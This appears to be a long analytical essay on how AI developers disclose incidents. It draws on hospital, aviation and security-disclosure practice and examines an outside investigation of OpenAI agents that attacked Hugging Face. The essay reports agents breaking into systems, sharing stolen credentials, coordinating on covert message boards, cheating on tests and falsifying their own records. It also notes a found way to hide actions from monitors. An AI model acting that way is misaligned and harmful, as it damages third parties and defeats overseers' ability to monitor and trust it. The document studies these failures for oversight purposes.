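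OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it to publish a flaw it finds in someone else's software if the software's maker is unlikely to act, or if disclosure is essential to protect third parties. An investigator examining OpenAI could reasonably ask for the same right. Unlike OpenAI, though, an investigator has usually promised confidentiality in return for access, and companies will share less if they expect investigators to break that promise.

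It would be better for the company and the investigator to agree, before the investigation begins, on when the investigator may warn affected parties. The agreement could let the investigator warn anyone the company has not notified within, say, two days of the investigator raising the matter. A company that already intends to notify victims gives up very little by signing.

Doctors who discover another hospital's mistake have a related problem, because they are treating the patient but the other hospital has the facts and the responsibility. *A Modified Communication and Optimal Resolution Program for Intersystem Medical Error Discovery* (Dossett, Miller and colleagues, 2019) sets out a protocol for adapting a hospital disclosure programme to such cases.

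### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Hospitals have long had the same fear of lawsuits that discourages AI companies from disclosing incidents. *Improving disclosure of medical error* cites research suggesting that doctors disclose only about 30% of errors. But some hospitals have adopted policies of disclosing errors, and researchers have measured how their legal costs changed.

The best-known programme began at the University of Michigan Health System in July 2001. When a patient is injured, experienced risk managers with clinical backgrounds investigate. If they find an error, the hospital admits fault and offers compensation. If they find none, the hospital explains why and defends itself in court if necessary. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error*, examined 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September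 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Other claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

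Lawsuits fell by about 65%. Other claims fell by less, and that fall could be due to chance. The hospital's total liability costs fell by 59% relative to its revenue. The monthly "after" rates cover the period from February 2003, when the programme was fully running, and the other figures start in July 2001.

Other changes could also explain the results of this before-and-after study, which had no comparison hospital. Michigan had limited some malpractice damages in 1994 and made patients give six months' notice before suing, and claims fell across the state from 2000 to 2007. Kachalia and colleagues point out that costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% lower than the hospital's actuaries had predicted, but that comparison depends on the accuracy of the prediction. Richard Boothman, a co-author, had also led the programme. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that honesty did not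 ruin the hospital than that it saved money.

It is also unclear how well the patients did. The share of closed claims that the hospital paid fell from 50.5% before the programme to 42.8% afterwards. Safer care may have prevented some injuries, and some patients may have wanted an apology more than a payment. But the hospital may have failed to disclose some errors, and Kachalia and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

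Later research supports a more cautious conclusion. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and most other measures did not change significantly. Liability did not get worse at any of them. *Breaking the Silence* reports that claims per 1,000 admissions stayed the same in Pennsylvania, which passed a law in 2002 to encourage disclosure. Claims that followed a disclosure settled for more, perhaps because hospitals disclosed the worst injuries.

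Apologies alone may do less. Many American states have passed laws that prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Ho and Liu, which found that malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with such laws. Their data covered only cases that ended in a payment, so they could not tell whether more patients sued. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that the laws made lawsuits more likely for doctors who don't perform surgery.

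Michigan's results may be a poor guide to what an AI developer can expect after disclosure. The hospital offered money along with its explanation, and Kachalia and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to disclosure without an offer. Patients also usually know that they are ill or injured, even if they don't know why, so they may sue whether or not the hospital tells them what happened. An organisation that has not noticed an AI agent on its server, however, would have no reason to sue until someone told it about the agent.

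The increase in incident reporting at the Michigan hospital may matter more to a developer than the legal costs. Reports to the hospital's risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Reporting had begun to rise before the programme, but the link to open disclosure evidently did not deter staff from reporting.

### Families before the press

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, must as far as practicable brief passengers' families about the accident, its causes and any other findings before it briefs the public. Congress imposed this duty in the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act of 1996, after bereaved families complained about how airlines and officials had treated them. In practice, investigators meet the families in private, answer questions and then give the press the same facts.

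The families are told before the press conference but cannot stop it. Services Australia wanted more control than that and sought a veto over OpenAI's announcement. Instead of granting a veto, an AI company could tell the affected party what it will publish and when, listen to corrections, and postpone only the details that would help another attacker.

US law also requires airlines to plan for notifying families. An airline must promise to tell a passenger's family as soon as it confirms that the passenger was on board, even if it has not confirmed the rest of the passenger list. An AI company searching billions of agent runs could follow the same rule and contact each victim once identified, before the search is finished.

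### What OpenAI told the affected parties

Of those affected, the moderator of the German wiki seems to have been told the least. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI ever contacted the moderator. The account names were a clue to where the posts came from, but anyone can put a company's name in a username. Once the posts had stopped, the moderator needed an explanation more than a warning, and the first detailed explanation came from Reuters and the outside researchers.

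OpenAI's other troubles may have contributed more to its delay than the wiki did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face attack. That might excuse a late technical report, but a short message to the moderator would have taken a few minutes.

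OpenAI treated Hugging Face much better. It told the company as soon as it had connected the two incidents. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out, so the message mainly helped explain the attack. Hugging Face's users needed a warning most urgently. On July 10, an agent had collected 14 exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them with other agents. The owners could protect themselves by replacing the credentials, as Hugging Face had advised before OpenAI knew of its own role.

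OpenAI's email to Services Australia was informative once somebody read it, but its subject was a "security vulnerability". Information Age reports that the agency's staff rated the incident's impact as low even after confirming the flaw. On September 16 the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI's team in Australia for more context. OpenAI therefore had people in the country who could have telephoned Services Australia in August. On September 17, officials arranged a call with OpenAI's security staff in San Francisco for five days later.

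At the October hearing, Jason Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates, according to The Straits Times. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has offered to pay for the work it caused Services Australia, Hugging Face or the wiki's moderator.

The promise of immediate notice also fills a gap in OpenAI's published framework. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* notes that complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer than the framework's limits of six and 12 business days. The extra time makes sense for publication, because a victim may need to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. But if the same delay applied to private notice, the people who most need to know would wait the longest.

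## What may be withheld, and for how long?

A company often has good reason to withhold some details of an incident from the public for a while, but it rarely has good reason to hide that the incident happened. Executives can cite six legitimate concerns: an unrepaired weakness, an intruder who is still active, a request from the police, personal data, trade secrets, and findings that may turn out to be wrong. Each justifies withholding only certain facts, and most stop applying at a point the company can name in advance. These concerns rarely justify keeping a warning from someone who needs it.

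### Unrepaired weaknesses

If a company explains how an AI agent broke into a system before anyone has repaired the flaw, criminals can use the same method. Security researchers handle this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the AI developer is in the researcher's position, because its agents have found flaws in other companies' products.

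CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the work as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" The main steps, based on CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and its related guidance, are:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the maker, or asks CERT/CC for help.
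2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case.
3. It contacts the maker and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt to do so.
4. While the maker works on a repair, CERT/CC may privately tell others who can help, or operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk.
5. CERT/CC or the maker gives the flaw a reference number. CERT/CC then shows a draft notice to the finder, the maker and companies that build on the software.
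6. They publish, and the flaw goes into public databases.

CERT/CC's 45-day limit applies whether or not a repair exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that a shorter limit wouldn't help, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. With no limit, researchers who feel ignored tend to publish everything to force the maker to act. CERT/CC allows more time when a repair requires changes to a technical standard, and less when attackers are already using the flaw. The security company VulnCheck, under its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, cuts its limit from 120 days to seven once it finds that attackers are using a flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps defenders from learning about it.

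Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw. If they meet that deadline, it waits up to 30 more days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the update. Since July 2025 it has also announced each report within about a week, naming the maker, the product and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that companies which build flawed software into their own products are often slow to pass on repairs, and calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". An AI developer could likewise announce early that an agent had exploited a flaw and explain the method later. OpenAI publicly named JFrog's product 22 days after telling the company about the flaw, well within either team's limit.

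It is harder to show that deadlines speed up repairs. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median time of 42 days. Fifteen took between 70 and 89 days and only three took longer than 90, which is consistent with makers working to the deadline. But there is no comparison group, and some makers might have been just as quick without a deadline. Another six flaws were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that once a flaw was public, makers were about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. That suggests that much of a deadline's effect comes from the threat of publication.

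Deadlines matter even more when the weakness is in the AI system's own behaviour. A developer may need months of retraining to stop an agent from cheating, and may never be sure the retraining worked, so a promise to publish "after the repair" could postpone disclosure indefinitely. The developer could instead publish by a fixed date and withhold only the instructions that would let others trigger the behaviour.

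### Active intruders

An intruder who learns from a public announcement that somebody has noticed them may have time to delete evidence or hide elsewhere. This can justify public silence until the company has shut the intruder out. The company can still warn affected parties in the meantime, preferably through a channel the intruder can't read.

The argument is much weaker when the intruder is the company's own AI agent. An agent with web access might read the announcement, but its developer can usually switch it off first. The concern remains if the agent has copied working passwords to places the developer doesn't control, because someone else could then use them.

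A continuing attack is sometimes a reason to disclose. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, even a simple acknowledgement from the maker can help users adjust their defences.

### Police and national security requests

Under US securities law, a listed company must disclose an incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Attorney General can postpone this deadline if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company or a government agency sends the request to the FBI, which assesses it and refers it to the Justice Department. According to ABA Banking Journal (2023), the FBI won't process a request that a company makes after deciding that the incident is material.

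The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify another 60 days, for a total of 120. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether to allow any further delay. If the Attorney General tells the company that the risk has ended sooner, the company has four business days to file.

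Guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023) stress that the publication itself must be dangerous, however serious the incident. Acceptable grounds include:

- attackers used a method for which no well-known defence exists;
- publication would expose sensitive government information to further attack;
- it would undermine repairs to a critical system;
- it would reveal a confidential source or disrupt a police operation.

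The delay can apply to only some of the facts. A company might have to disclose when an attack happened but not how.

The department doesn't appear to grant these delays routinely, but nobody outside government seems to have an exact count. A senior official said in June 2024 that the department had delayed disclosures "on a number of occasions", but gave no figure (Ervine, 2024, *Cybersecurity*). The telephone company AT&T used the procedure that year. It filed its disclosure on July 12, 84 days after learning that somebody claimed to have copied its call logs (Friedman, 2024, *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval*).

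The technology company F5 learned on August 9, 2025, that hackers backed by a foreign government had entered its systems. The U.S. Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on September 12, and F5 disclosed the attack on October 15, 67 days after learning of it. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) does not give the department's reason, though CyberScoop attributes the delay to law enforcement considerations.

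Government approval does not explain F5's first month of silence. Approval has to come within four business days of the materiality decision, so if everyone followed the rules, F5 decided that the attack was material no earlier than September 8. That may be reasonable, because F5 had to work out what the hackers had taken. But the law firm Hagens Berman questions this timing in *F5, Inc. (FFIV) Investigation*, a page where it seeks clients who lost money on F5's shares.

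Banks think the procedure is too restrictive. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, written on behalf of financial trade groups, calls it "complex and narrow" and asks the SEC to scrap the disclosure rule. It argues that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure and warn potential victims. But the procedure at least requires someone outside the company to decide whether secrecy is necessary, and for how long.

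Private companies such as OpenAI have no such deadline to postpone. If the police ask one to stay quiet, it can ask for the reason and an end date in writing, and later publish the dates of the delay, as F5 did. A police request would seldom prevent the company from telling its regulator, but it might justify waiting to warn an affected party if, for example, the police suspected one of that party's employees.

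### Personal data and trade secrets

Personal data is the only one of the six concerns that might justify withholding information permanently. The public has no need to know which patients' records an agent read, now or in ten years. But the company can usually publish how many people were affected and what kind of data the agent reached, unless the group is so small that readers could identify them. Privacy also doesn't justify keeping the facts from the people affected or the organisation that holds their records. Transcripts need checking for personal data too, because an agent may quote whatever it has read.

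A trade secret can also stay secret for years, but the category is narrower than executives may want. US law requires that the owner take reasonable steps to protect the information and that the information have economic value because other people don't know it. A training method can qualify, but an embarrassing internal message seldom would, because its release might hurt the company without helping a competitor build anything.

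The two are sometimes hard to tell apart, as with the figures that OpenAI removed from METR and Redwood's report to protect its intellectual property. In such cases, the company could let someone bound by confidentiality check the material. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to keep material from rivals, and so from the public, but a poor reason to keep it from a regulator that can protect it.

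### Uncertain findings

Investigators often misunderstand an incident at first. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Ajeya Cotra told The New York Times that their view had "changed in big ways" over that time, and that they learned some of the most important concepts only on the last day. For example, they initially thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

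Better evidence contributed to these changes. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to overrepresent agents that took part. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some duplicates, from agents that had used the message board.

The final report shows how to publish before everything is settled. It labels its main answers preliminary and lists what the researchers could not rule out. To estimate how much they had missed, the researchers traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Readers learn much more from this estimate than from a general warning that the data might be incomplete.

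A company can usually confirm early that an incident happened, roughly when, and what the affected parties should do, but motives, causes and totals take longer to establish. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and nothing since has cast doubt on that, but its explanation of the models' motive turned out to be wrong. A company should also wait for strong evidence before it blames someone else, because a later correction may not repair the damage.

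A false reassurance is usually worse than a false alarm, because changing a password unnecessarily takes only a few minutes, while users who wrongly hear that they are safe may leave criminals with access to their accounts. Companies often try to avoid false reassurance by writing that they have "no evidence" of further harm, but this could mean either that they searched thoroughly and found nothing or that they have hardly looked. F5 used the phrase repeatedly, but it also wrote that outside firms had reviewed part of its assessment and that it was still examining files containing some customers' information.

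A useful interim statement is dated, lists what the company knows, what it doesn't know and which records it has checked, and gives the date of the next update. When a finding changes, the company should correct it visibly and leave the old version available. This lets the company disclose what it knows before it reaches a conclusion. Critics will still quote the mistakes, but they would probably also criticize the company for a month of silence.

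### Silence and half-truths

American securities law treats silence differently from a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, prohibits a company from omitting a material fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule. The court illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake. He is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, but he tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

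A court therefore asks what a reasonable investor would have understood from the statement, and whether the missing fact makes that understanding wrong. The fact must also be material. One test, given in Paul, Weiss' *The DOJ FBI Release Guidance Regarding New Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, is whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Investors who sue must also prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. The rule covers private share sales, so it applies to OpenAI.

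Silence is still unlawful when another rule requires disclosure, as with a prospectus or a Form 8-K. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Form 8-K doesn't require a company to state whether an incident is over or whether attackers compromised any data. But a company that chooses to say it has contained an attack may mislead investors if it doesn't also say that an intruder still has working passwords.

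Consumers have similar protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, without having to prove intent. Even a true statement can mislead, as when Cruise told journalists that its car had braked but not that it had dragged a pedestrian.

OpenAI's July 21 statement is a harder case. It didn't mention what happened in May, which could have led readers to assume that there had been no warning. Calling the findings preliminary doesn't fix this, because that only accounts for what a company has yet to learn and doesn't excuse omitting what it already knows. Much would depend on whether the people who wrote the statement knew about May, and whether investors would have cared.

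### Sorting the facts of one incident

Suppose a developer discovers on May 8 that one of its AI agents broke into a hospital's booking system on May 4. The agent was supposed to compare the prices of medical equipment. Instead, it exploited an unknown flaw in the booking software, read 212 patients' appointments and copied a staff password that still works. In April, an engineer had seen another agent try something similar. The developer switches the agent off and tells the hospital and the software's maker on May 8. The next day, the police ask it not to reveal that a hospital was involved until May 23, because they think a criminal may have used the same flaw there.

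| Fact | Decision | Why | When this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent broke into an outside organisation's system and read sensitive personal records | Publish now | Nothing justifies withholding it | |
| An engineer saw similar behaviour in April | Publish now | Readers might otherwise think there had been no warning | |
| The developer doesn't know why the agent did it, or whether it entered other systems | Publish now, marked as unknown | Readers need to know the limits of the findings | At the next update, on May 15 |
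| Which staff password the agent copied | Tell affected parties only | The hospital must replace it | The danger ends when the hospital does so, but the public still has no need for the detail |
| Whose appointments the agent read | Tell affected parties only | The hospital must inform the patients | Never |
| Details of the training method that may have caused the behaviour | Tell the regulator only | It is a trade secret | When it becomes public or loses its value |
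| The police inquiry | Tell the regulator only | Publicity could alert a suspect | May 23, unless the police justify more time |
| How the flaw works | Publish after repair | Other hospitals use the software | On repair, or on June 22 if there is none |

June 22 is 45 days after the developer first contacted the maker. Under Project Zero's rule, the deadline would be August 6. The earlier date seems better here because a criminal may already be using the flaw. If the police confirm that, the maker should warn other hospitals at once, even if it can only advise them to disconnect the software.

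More than one row applies to the hospital's name. The developer has to withhold it until May 23 because of the police request, and the hospital may then need a few more days to contact its patients before they read about the incident in the news. The first public statement should therefore refer to an "outside organisation", which is vague but doesn't make the incident sound harmless.

The developer's lawyers would probably object most to publishing the April sighting, since a plaintiff could use it to argue that the developer had ignored a warning. Legal privilege may protect what the engineer told the lawyers about it, but not the fact that the engineer saw it.

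## How independent is an investigator whom the company invites in?

METR and Redwood drew their own conclusions about the attack on Hugging Face and contradicted OpenAI's earlier explanation of why its agents had done it. But OpenAI chose the dates they could study, supplied the records they used and could remove any non-public fact from their report. The report is still fairly trustworthy about what the agents did during the attack, though the investigators had no mandate to assess how OpenAI's staff behaved.

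### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on July 29, eight days after OpenAI admitted its role. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Wijk and colleagues describe the terms in their report, as OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could.

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access to an internal server that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

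The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym, the test they were taking, contribute to the behaviour?

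The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had published on July 28 as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question is fair because most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake, but the answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the people who designed the test.

The agreement left out other questions in METR's guide, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

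The question about a wider pattern became urgent nine days after the report came out, when Reuters revealed the German wiki. The agents had stopped posting there on June 22, four days before the start of the period OpenAI had chosen. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the start date to exclude the wiki, and its stated reason for the date is plausible. The investigators still learned of part of the pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and the investigators reported this in a footnote.

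The investigators could read the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and had spoken in some depth to nine researchers. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was false.

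The investigators had no access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking up a model that had just attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun it with, say, different instructions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

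### Whether the records were complete

An investigator who relies on the company for records needs some way to tell what is missing. On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board, found 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts it had supplied covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

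On August 3, the investigators had asked for broader data but said they could go ahead without it if their report explained the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. After the test showed how large the gap was, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts. In about 7% of these, they found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, apparently as experiments. OpenAI could have refused the third visit, and the public report would then have missed the falsified records.

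The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. Reading 14 hours a day, the three of them would have had less than 12 minutes for each transcript, and many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised a deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

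Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express. He and his colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. A rival company's model would at least not have been involved in the attack, but it is unclear whether the terms allowed them to use one, and OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

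Money was probably a smaller problem for METR's independence than access, because METR can find other donors but only OpenAI can let it read OpenAI's transcripts. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such work but to accept free credits for running the company's models. The team used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI, mostly because there was so much data. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so the credits were worth less than 1% of what it had raised from other sources.

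### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators sent OpenAI six drafts between August 1 and August 21, and OpenAI replied four times, the last time two days before publication. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

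The report marks several removals. OpenAI justified nearly all of them as protecting its intellectual property. The removed details include how OpenAI trained and used the main model, how long the transcripts were, and how often the agents' working environments had reset. The investigators warn that they may have rounded the numbers in a chart of these resets, in a way they deliberately do not describe.

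OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the public could read. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI has a legitimate concern that a rival might use a model's reasoning to work out how OpenAI trains it. But the agents wrote in a clipped private jargon that the investigators sometimes misunderstood, and readers can't check a paraphrase against the original words.

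At the top of the report is a redaction summary statement, which lets readers know whether anything important is missing. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI removes a fact from the draft.
2. If the investigators think the fact was important to their conclusions, they try to agree with OpenAI on a sentence that describes what is missing.
3. If they can't agree, the investigators change the statement at the top to warn readers that OpenAI removed something important.

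According to the published statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. So the investigators never had to take the third step, which was to put a warning at the top of the first page. The threat of that warning probably gave them some bargaining power, because journalists would have asked about it.

The assurance covers only the investigators' conclusions on the seven questions. Staff conduct was out of scope. If a message had shown that an OpenAI manager saw the agents' activity on July 9 and ignored it (nothing suggests this happened), OpenAI could have removed the message and the investigators could still truthfully have published the same statement. The assurance also doesn't cover records that OpenAI never supplied.

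Whether a missing fact is important is also a matter of judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which used a similar statement, acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that METR did not mention each removal.

### The wish to be invited back

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in the fifth footnote of the Hugging Face report that they were "consciously aware that we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main claims. METR similarly acknowledges in the *Frontier Risk Report* that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

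Investigators rarely admit this, and the admission helps readers decide what to trust. Concern about access is more likely to have softened the tone or the choice of examples than to have changed a count of 1,200 agents, which OpenAI's own staff could check. The report also includes plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. The parts to read most sceptically are the judgements about OpenAI, such as that it was "very forthcoming" or that the investigation set an excellent precedent.

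The investigators had reason to be cautious for the public's sake as well as their own. If a harsh report persuaded four other companies to keep outsiders away from their next incidents, the public might learn less overall. But an investigator can use this argument to excuse almost any omission, and readers can't check whether it holds in a particular case.

Financial auditors have the same problem, because the company they examine pays them and can replace them. US law reduces this pressure. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over its accounts. AI companies have no such duty when they dismiss an outside investigator. In the *Frontier Risk Report* exercise, METR let companies withdraw without the public finding out.

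### How the terms compare

OpenAI's control over METR's work changed several times in 2026. On June 26, METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, which gave OpenAI a veto over the whole text. A month later, OpenAI agreed to a report on a much more embarrassing subject, and this time it could remove only non-public facts.

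METR had already obtained better publication terms for the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. Each company could decide which of its own non-public information METR disclosed, but none could veto the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

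OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access in a separate exercise from July 21 to August 11. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and had to use OpenAI's computers. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not reveal on their own that it had done so.

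Some of this secrecy was justified, because the researchers had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. But a reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed one technical detail or the most damaging finding. The researchers said they expected more transparency in future.

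According to METR, Anthropic also let one of METR's researchers work inside the company for weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. METR has since reviewed two sections of the risk report Anthropic issued in August. It doesn't appear to have published an investigation of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. METR's list of updates didn't include one as of November 23, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so the absence isn't conclusive.

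In September, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the promise. The evaluators can't read staff messages on Slack, can speak only to certain people, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including internal incidents, but its first assessment will cover a single training run.

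Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, obtained the clearest publication terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for what employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found independent proof or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers that it had refused.

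A blank in the table means the term is unclear.

| Work | Scope | Access | Payment | Company review | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | Seven questions about agents' behaviour, June 26 to July 13 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | No fee; about $400,000 in credits | Four rounds of comments | Any non-public information; investigators could warn readers | Yes, after redaction |
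| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Risk of agents running without permission inside four companies | Internal models, their raw reasoning, non-public answers | METR's standard policy is no fee | Courtesy draft one week ahead | Each company's non-public information; METR noted removals it thought highly relevant | Yes, but companies could withdraw silently |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol test | One model before release | The model, its raw reasoning, some written answers | METR's standard policy is no fee | Approval required | | Only with approval |
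| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitors | Weaknesses in the monitoring system | Code, documents, some staff, under escort | METR's standard policy is no fee | OpenAI received the full report | Sensitive information; researchers could not independently disclose removals | Broad summary only |
| METR, Anthropic's monitors | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Three weeks inside, with internal systems | METR's standard policy is no fee | | | |
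| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, staff | | OpenAI must confirm staff statements that Apollo can't prove | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | Two reports |

Investigators got more sensitive information from the three weeks inside OpenAI's code than from the six days with transcripts, and OpenAI kept more of it private. Companies commonly ask for more secrecy in return for deeper access, because showing outsiders more is riskier. Apollo's terms suggest that this trade-off isn't fixed, but how often OpenAI uses its power to redact won't be clear until Apollo's reports come out.

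### The critics and the replies

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, made one of the strongest criticisms of the investigation, in which Redwood had taken part. He told The New York Times that it covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He wanted to know more about how the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, which they continued to do after July 13. That would have shown how much danger OpenAI had been in and whether its repairs were adequate.

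Heidy Khlaaf said AI companies often ignore safety and security practices that the nuclear and aircraft industries have established. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI limited this investigation. Public bodies with legal powers investigate air crashes, so his comparison is an argument for giving an official body that job in AI.

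Representative Greg Casar objected to OpenAI's treating the investigation as public disclosure. In a letter to Altman quoted by Mother Jones, he wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He and other members of the House had asked for the company's internal incident logs by August 24 and received only some of them, a week late. Casar is right that an outside report can't replace the records. But publishing the transcripts in full would have exposed attack methods and other people's credentials, so Congress had a better claim to them than the public did.

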